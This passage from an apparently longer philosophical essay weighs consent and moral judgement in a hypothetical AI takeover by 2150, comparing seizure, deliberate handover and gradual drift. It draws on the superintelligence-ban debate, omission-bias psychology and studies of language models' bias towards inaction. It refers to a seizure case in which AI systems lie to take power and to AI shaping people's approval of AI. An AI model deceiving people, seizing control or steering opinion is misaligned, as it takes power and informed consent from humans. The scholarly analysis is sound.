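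None of the three matched cases is gradual enough for her. About a quarter of a million generations separate us from the ancestor we share with chimps, but only about five human generations will pass between now and 2150.

A slower change would still have the problem that people can endorse every step without endorsing the whole, as the self-torturer does. Suppose each generation is happy with a successor that shares 90 per cent of its values, and lost values are never recovered. After five generations, 59 per cent of the original values remain. After 22, only about 10 per cent do, though nobody ever approved of exchanging the first generation for the last.

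Jefferson might reply that the first generation's consent isn't needed, because that generation is dead and the earth doesn't belong to it. This is a good argument. A medieval bishop would probably be horrified by modern Europe, and few of us think he should have had a veto over it. But the problem of consent is more serious when the steps also take away people's power, because at some point a generation's endorsement no longer affects what happens next. Before each decision, someone could at least tell living people where ten more changes of the same size would lead, so that they could consider the overall direction as well as the next step.

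The other difficulty is that people's approval may depend on what they have been taught to like. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce more and more of the culture that forms people's opinions. If the stories Nina grew up with, the tutor who taught her history and the assistant that answers her questions all came from AI systems, her approval of those systems is weak evidence that they deserve it. An election victory would be similarly weak evidence of a candidate's merit if the candidate owned all the newspapers and had written the schoolbooks.

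Parents, priests and advertisers have always shaped what people want, so outside influence alone can't invalidate someone's approval. The philosopher John Christman suggests asking whether a person would have resisted acquiring a desire if she had paid attention to how she was acquiring it. Someone who learned to love music from her father would usually be glad to find out how it happened, but she probably wouldn't be glad to find out that a company had adjusted her AI assistant to make her less interested in politics. The test is unreliable if AI has also shaped her idea of what is worth resisting.

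A better check would be to compare her views with those of people who grew up differently. If some communities kept human teachers and made their own films and newspapers, we could give them the same facts and ask whether they approved of the transition. If they approved about as often as everyone else, we would have more reason to trust the general approval. Such communities might be rare by 2100, so it would make sense to protect some in advance.

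Hume observed that approval tends to follow power. He writes that people at first obey a conqueror out of fear, but over time come to regard his family as their rightful rulers. By 2150, the survivors in the seizure case might therefore be just as content with AI rule as those in the other two cases. If approval after the fact were enough to excuse a transition, the seizure would be as excusable as the drift.

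### A demand for public consent

Many people would prefer to settle the question of consent before humans hand anything over to AI. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence (reproduced in Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". Early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. By June 2026, the institute listed more than 134,000 signatures.

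Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, complained that nobody building these systems had been "asking humanity if this is OK". Others have since made the same complaint more angrily. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) accuses AI companies of deploying very dangerous technology without the people's consent. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says he wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) replies that such a process would begin with the question of whether to build AI at all. Anthropic once helped gather about 1,000 Americans to suggest rules for its AI system, Claude, but Lovely objects that in this kind of exercise people can say only how they would adjust the technology.

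Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, called the Statement counterproductive. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz reports Ball's argument that nobody would enjoy signing a version that explained how the ban would work, since the ban might need a global body with almost unlimited power. Ball also didn't see how safety research could continue if nobody could build a system until they had proved it safe. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter.

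Scott Alexander answered that people can declare what they want first and work out a plan later. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that campaigners demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are much easier to enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a possible treaty and concedes that the treaty would create some risk of authoritarian government, though less than the present course does.

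A ban on superintelligence also binds people who haven't agreed to it. Someone with an incurable disease might want to take the risk, and if she dies while scientists are still debating, lifting the ban later won't help her. The ban is easier to justify to most other people because later generations can lift it, but they couldn't undo the creation of an uncontrollable superintelligence.

This also answers one of Mowshowitz's readers, who asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had met the Statement's conditions. Probably none has. Nobody voted on whether to adopt cars, for example, but people could later demand speed limits and seat belts. Advance consent matters more when there may be no chance to correct a mistake.

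"Buy-in" is a looser standard than consent, however, and polls suggest that the public is far from buying in. The institute's own survey found that 64 per cent of Americans wanted superintelligence delayed until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which over half of US voters opposed building it. But public opinion can change for bad reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, remembers people there saying that they had to "sell the public on AGI" or the public wouldn't let them build it. A successful advertising campaign might produce strong buy-in without anyone understanding the decision better, and the Statement doesn't give the public a way to change its mind after the ban ends.

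The Statement also does little about drift. Its organisers want AI tools for medicine, science and business, and processing insurance claims or drafting a tax law does not require superintelligence. Companies could fully obey the ban while people kept losing influence with each purchase of such tools, and the public would still not have been asked whether it accepts the combined loss.

An assembly could ask about both. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly to decide how fast AI should advance, with members who reflect humanity's diversity and are independent of AI companies and national governments. They could spend months questioning experts, which would make them better informed than most voters in a referendum, though billions of people would have to accept the judgement of a few. Nina couldn't be a member, but the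 assembly could appoint someone to argue for her interests, much as Wales has a commissioner to look after those of future generations. This person couldn't consent for Nina, but could oppose any plan that she would be unable to reverse.

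## How do people in fact judge acts, omissions and slow change?

Members of a citizens' assembly would judge a transition to AI partly by instinct, much as philosophers do when they decide that Bob may drive past the boulder but may not push it. Psychologists have studied some of these instincts for more than 35 years. Most of their experiments are about vaccines, trains and dishonest tennis players rather than AI, but they show which features of a story change people's judgments, and they give some reason to doubt those judgments.

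### Vaccines and salad dressing

In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children, and people named the highest vaccine death rate they would accept. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept anything up to 9 in 10,000. Baron and Ritov (1994) report in *Reference points and omission bias* that most people named a much lower figure. The average among them was about 5 in 10,000, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

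Psychologists use the term *omission bias* for the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. The bias shrank sharply when Ritov and Baron told participants that a hypothetical vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway. People seem to dislike exchanging one set of victims for another, even when the exchange saves lives.

Real parents may also show omission bias. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues sent surveys to 200 subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Mothers who showed the bias were more likely to resist vaccination. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb dispute that reluctance to vaccinate reveals a general preference for inaction. Critics point out that the questions require people to balance tiny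 probabilities, and that many people have fixed beliefs about risking a child's life.

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, avoided these problems with simpler stories. In one, John has dinner the night before a tennis final against Ivan Lendl, a much better player who is allergic to cayenne pepper. John either recommends a salad dressing that contains the pepper or says nothing when Lendl orders it himself. In the other, a witness to a car accident wants to protect the guilty driver, so she either lies to the police or keeps quiet. Of 57 students, 65 per cent thought John's silence was less immoral than his recommendation, and 68 per cent thought the same of the witness's silence and her lie. Only one student thought John's silence was more immoral, and none thought the witness's was.

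Perhaps the students assumed that John was keener to harm Lendl when he spoke up. In a second experiment, John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it. Of 36 people, 33 agreed that John's intention was the same whether or not he spoke, and only 10 of those 33 still thought speaking was worse. So when the intentions plainly matched, as in Rachels's bathtub cases, most people did not judge the act worse than the omission. But Spranca and colleagues had also changed other details, so matching the intentions may not explain the whole drop.

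Most people also care more about large differences in outcome than about whether someone acts or does nothing. In another experiment, an infection had a 20 per cent chance of causing brain damage, and the treatment had a 15 per cent chance. People rated doing nothing above treatment in only 13 per cent of comparisons. But when the researchers swapped the two risks, people preferred the more dangerous treatment in just 2 per cent.

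The basic finding has held up fairly well. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one ending to each story and so couldn't compare them. People who read about a harmful act still judged it more immoral than others judged the omission, by a little under half a standard deviation. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who read about the act would give the harsher rating roughly 62 per cent of the time. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), which combined 21 samples, found a similar average effect, with some signs that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions about what to do.

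Verdicts on real quarrels show similar but smaller differences. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* examined how users of an online forum judged people who described their own behaviour. They condemned about 43 per cent of people who had deliberately deceived someone and 35 per cent of those who had only concealed something. For intentional and unintended harm, the figures were 39 and 35 per cent. The AI systems lied in the seizure case but only failed to give warning in the drift case, so we might expect people to condemn the seizure more. In real quarrels, though, people who lie also differ from people who conceal in other ways, including how much damage they do.

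### Which judgement comes first?

Many of the students who judged John more harshly for speaking said that he had played a larger part in causing the stomach ache. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinction between acts and omissions generally affects moral judgement in this way, because people see an act as more of a cause than an omission. The distinction between means and side effects instead changes what people think someone intended.

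If so, how people judge drift may depend on whom they see as its cause. Spranca and colleagues suggest that a person seems less of a cause when another cause is obvious, as when Lendl chooses the dressing himself. Almost everyone in the drift case can point to another cause. The developer can point to the managers who bought its software, the managers to their competitors, and the competitors to customers who wanted lower prices. People might therefore judge each of them leniently, whether or not they deserve it.

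Moral judgement can also affect what people count as "doing" something. *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments* (Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2008) reports two experiments in which people were more likely to describe behaviour as doing, instead of allowing, if they thought it was morally bad. Similarly, in experiments about dying patients, people tended to say that the doctor allowed the patient's life to end if the patient wanted to die, even if the doctor gave her a lethal injection. When the patient wanted to live, they tended to say that the doctor ended her life, even if the doctor only withheld treatment.

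This threatens to make the doctrine of doing and allowing circular. Under the doctrine, an act is harder to justify because it does harm. But if we call something "doing harm" partly because we already disapprove of it, we can't then use that description to explain why we disapprove. Suppose two people disagree about whether the insurer should have dismissed its claims handlers. The one who objects will tend to say that the insurer harmed the handlers, while the other will say that it stopped helping them. Each description follows from a moral view, so neither can settle the disagreement.

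Other evidence suggests that the two judgements are more separate. In *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues found that a person's intentions affected whether people thought an act was wrong, while the order of its good and bad effects affected whether they called it a killing. They conclude that people don't base their moral judgements on whether they classify an act as a killing. This reduces the circularity but doesn't help the doctrine much, since it suggests that the classification may shape our moral judgements less than philosophers have supposed.

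Defenders of the doctrine can reply that they don't rely on everyday labels. Foot and Quinn offered definitions that we can apply before deciding whether an act was wrong. Woollard's account is more open to the objection, because it sometimes requires us to know who was entitled to a barrier before we can say whether removing it did harm.

### Small steps

Stopping a gradual change requires someone to act. In Ritov and Baron's *Status-quo and omission biases*, people preferred inaction even when it meant that things would change. A voter who would never have approved a handover to AI might therefore let one continue, because ending it would mean passing a law and accepting responsibility for the disruption.

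People may also fail to notice gradual change. In experiments published in 2009, Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman asked people to check someone else's estimates of how much money was in jars of pennies. The checkers earned more if they approved high estimates. Some checkers saw estimates that rose a little each round until they were far too high, while others saw estimates that were not inflated at first and then suddenly jumped. Checkers were more likely to approve the inflated estimates when the increase had been gradual.

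It would be unwise to rely on Gino and Bazerman's 2009 paper alone. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers, which she denies. Gradualness also doesn't always make wrongdoing easier. In 2017, Nils Köbis and colleagues found that people playing a bribery game were more likely to commit serious corruption when they could do it in one step than when they had to work up to it. That experiment tested what people would do themselves, while Gino and Bazerman tested what people would let others do. Both findings could be right, and drift involves both kinds of choice.

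Frances Moore and colleagues (2019) analysed more than 2 billion Twitter posts and found that Americans remarked less on unusual temperatures once they had experienced them for a few years. They seemed to base their idea of normal weather on roughly the previous two to eight years. Yet the language of their posts suggested that extreme temperatures still made them unhappy. If people adjust to a loss of influence in the same way, they might stop mentioning it long before they stopped minding, so their silence would be poor evidence that they had accepted it.

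### Extinction and successors

In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published studies of how 2,507 people in Britain and the United States think about human extinction. Most wanted to prevent it. The researchers then tested Parfit's claim that the step from a catastrophe with some survivors to one with none is worse than the step from peace to the first catastrophe, but with the first catastrophe killing 80 per cent of people instead of his 99. Fewer than a quarter of people in the basic version of the test agreed with him.

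The answers changed with the scenario. Nearly half agreed with Parfit when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and a similar share did when the victims were zebras. Agreement also rose when the researchers reminded people of the long-term consequences, and reached about three quarters when they said that humanity would otherwise have a wonderful future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on immediate deaths and suffering, and that when there are no deaths to think about, they pay more attention to what would be lost.

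Nobody dies early in any of the three matched cases, so these results suggest people would think more about the lost human future than they do when they hear about a massacre. Their reaction to the AI successors is harder to predict. A wonderful future for the successors might make replacement seem more acceptable, or it might remind people of the future humans could have had. Schubert and colleagues didn't ask about successors, so we can't tell which from their results.

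Recent polls don't settle this either. The two mentioned earlier found most Americans opposed to building superintelligence, at least for now. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 Americans, published in September 2025, around six in ten said they wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. This is relevant to drift, but someone might want more control over her AI assistant and still be happy for AI to draft her country's laws.

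None of these questions covers whether people would accept conscious, contented successors, or whether they think a deliberate handover would be worse than a slow loss of control. People might oppose building superintelligence because they fear being killed, fear unemployment or object to replacement itself. The applause at Faggella's symposium is no better evidence of public opinion, since people who attend an event about worthy successors are not a random sample.

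### Advice from a chatbot

People increasingly ask AI systems for moral advice, so the systems' tendencies could affect how a transition goes. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, gave 13 moral dilemmas to four language models and a representative US sample of 285 people. The dilemmas included whether to allow assisted suicide and whether to report unethical practices at work. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. In further studies with 474 and 491 people, most of the models, unlike the human participants, also tended to answer "no" whatever the question's wording, so rephrasing it could reverse their advice.

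The models did better than people on nine problems where self-interest conflicted with the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought, recommending the unselfish choice more often. This matters for drift because a model like this might advise the insurance manager to keep her staff even though her own contribution is tiny.

The bias towards inaction probably comes from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and found both biases in the chatbot version but not in the version without that training. In Dolan's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025), Maier, one of the three researchers, calls this a paradox, because the companies were trying to make the models behave well. He adds that nobody has yet shown how much the biased advice influences the people who receive it.

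*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including some newer ones, on 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will kill the deer to end its suffering if the driver asks. In the second, the friend is about to kill it and will stop only if the driver objects. A model that answers "no" both to asking and to objecting leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second.

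| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% |

In all three families where Lee and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model, the larger showed less omission bias. For example, the rate fell from 49 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B to 11 per cent in the 70B version. These figures probably overstate how often the problem arises, because Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas on which moral theories disagree. Among the first eight models they tested, the average rate was 30 per cent on these dilemmas but about 17 per cent on a random selection. AI companies have since released much stronger models than those in the table.

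Asking Gemma 3 12B to reason step by step reduced its rate of double "no" answers from 55 to 10 per cent, though it then answered "yes" both times in 23 per cent of pairs. Some other prompts increased the rate of double "no" answers. When Lee and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to imagine the situation with the default reversed, its rate rose from 6 to 68 per cent. Philosophers often recommend this kind of exercise to people to check their consistency.

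Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers in such tests could change with details as small as whether the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" or "Case 1" and "Case 2". A model whose answers change with the labels may not have a stable moral view to measure.

A consistent preference for inaction would slow a gradual handover to AI at first, but help make it permanent once it had happened. Suppose a minister asks a chatbot whether to hand the tax office over to AI. It advises against this, but she does it anyway. Ten years later, her successor asks whether to bring back human inspectors, and the chatbot advises against that too.

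### Are these intuitions mistakes?

The word "bias" already takes a side. Spranca and colleagues say openly that they assume, on the strength of arguments by Bennett and others, that acts and omissions with the same intentions and outcomes are morally equal. If the assumption is wrong, the students who thought better of John's silence may simply have been right. The same goes for the deer. Someone who thinks that she may not order a killing but needn't prevent one can answer "no" twice without contradicting herself. (She would have a harder time defending a change of mind that depended only on how someone worded the question.)

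To show that these intuitions are mistaken, a critic needs a *debunking argument*, which explains why people would have them even if acts and omissions were morally equal. According to Spranca and colleagues, people who fail to act often don't know about the harm or don't intend it, so it is usually sensible to judge them less harshly. We learn this rule and go on applying it even when someone tells us that the knowledge and intentions are identical. They compare us to a student who learns that the area of a parallelogram is base times height and then uses the formula on a trapezoid.

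They also suggest that the distinction is self-serving, because if we are responsible only for the harm we do, we needn't worry much about the harm we could prevent. This suspicion especially fits an AI company that says it merely supplies a tool and lets society decide what to do with it. It fits the doctrine as a whole less well, because following the doctrine can also require great sacrifice. At the bridge, for example, Maria has to die because she may not run over Wilfred.

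The philosopher Tamara Horowitz offered a third explanation in 1998. She argued that Quinn's intuitions about rescue cases could result from loss aversion, our tendency to give more weight to a loss than to a missed gain of the same size. Killing someone seems to impose a loss, while failing to save him seems only to withhold a gain. But whether we see a loss or a missed gain depends on our starting point, which can change with how the case is described. Kamm replied that the distinction between losses and missed gains doesn't match the distinction between killing and letting die. A man who drowns because nobody threw him a lifebelt has suffered a loss, but the bystanders only allowed it.

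*Doing, Allowing, Framing* (Colombo, 2024) describes how research on framing has cast doubt on intuitions about doing and allowing more generally. If a verdict changes when only the description does, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. In *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, Bartels (2008) found that presentation also mattered when he asked people about policies that would damage a natural resource to prevent greater damage. People who judged one policy alone were influenced by moral rules against doing harm. When they saw the harmful policy beside the alternative of allowing the greater damage, only the total damage affected their approval.

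A critic of the doctrine will say that people reason better when they can compare the options. A defender can say that putting two totals side by side makes people focus on the numbers and neglect everything else. We can't tell from the experiment who is right, and in the tennis story most people still distinguished acts from omissions when they read the endings together. The two results may be consistent because many people give weight to the distinction when the harms are equal but consider it outweighed when acting would prevent much more harm.

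The general reply to debunking is that a belief can have a psychological explanation and still be true. Evolution may explain why we are good at counting, but that doesn't cast doubt on arithmetic, because ancestors who miscounted predators were less likely to survive. Moral intuitions are harder to defend this way, since it is less clear how false ones would have reduced anyone's chances of survival. But that problem affects all moral intuitions, including the intuition that everyone's suffering counts equally. A consequentialist who uses it against the doctrine of doing and allowing needs to explain why it doesn't also undermine her own starting points.

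Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, offers a narrower defence of moral intuition. He looks at intuitions about whether a feature of a situation matters morally at all, rather than verdicts on whole cases, and thinks the evidence about them is encouraging for people who rely on intuition. For instance, someone could be sure that it matters whether officials intended to replace humanity, but be easily swayed about how much it matters.

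The doctrine has support beyond people's reactions to stories. Woollard argues that our bodies and belongings would not really be ours without it, and this argument would still stand even if everyone's reaction to the boulder were a quirk of attention. The experiments are a bigger problem for someone who has no argument for the distinction and simply feels that drifting into a loss of control is more innocent than choosing it. Her feeling could easily come from how many other people she can blame, or from how slowly the loss happened.

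### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study seems to have described the same replacement to people as a seizure, a decision and a drift, which would be necessary to learn how they judge the three routes. The experiments on omission bias cover a single decision by one person, the research on extinction compares outcomes instead of routes, and the polls on AI don't compare routes either.

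This could be tested cheaply by having each participant read one of the three histories, each ending with the same account of the world in 2150. Participants would then say how bad the outcome was, whether anyone acted wrongly, and who was to blame. If the route made as much difference as John's recommendation did, about 80 people per history would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting a difference less than half that size would take about 400. Another group could read all three histories together, to see whether the differences disappeared as they did for Bartels.

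The first question would be the most informative, because the world of 2150 is identical in all three histories. People who rated that world worse after a seizure would be letting their view of how it came about affect their view of the result, unless they explained that the deception was part of what made the outcome bad. The researcher would also have to ask about the humans and the AI systems separately, because someone might condemn the systems for lying and still blame humans more in the drift case, where humans brought about most of the change themselves.
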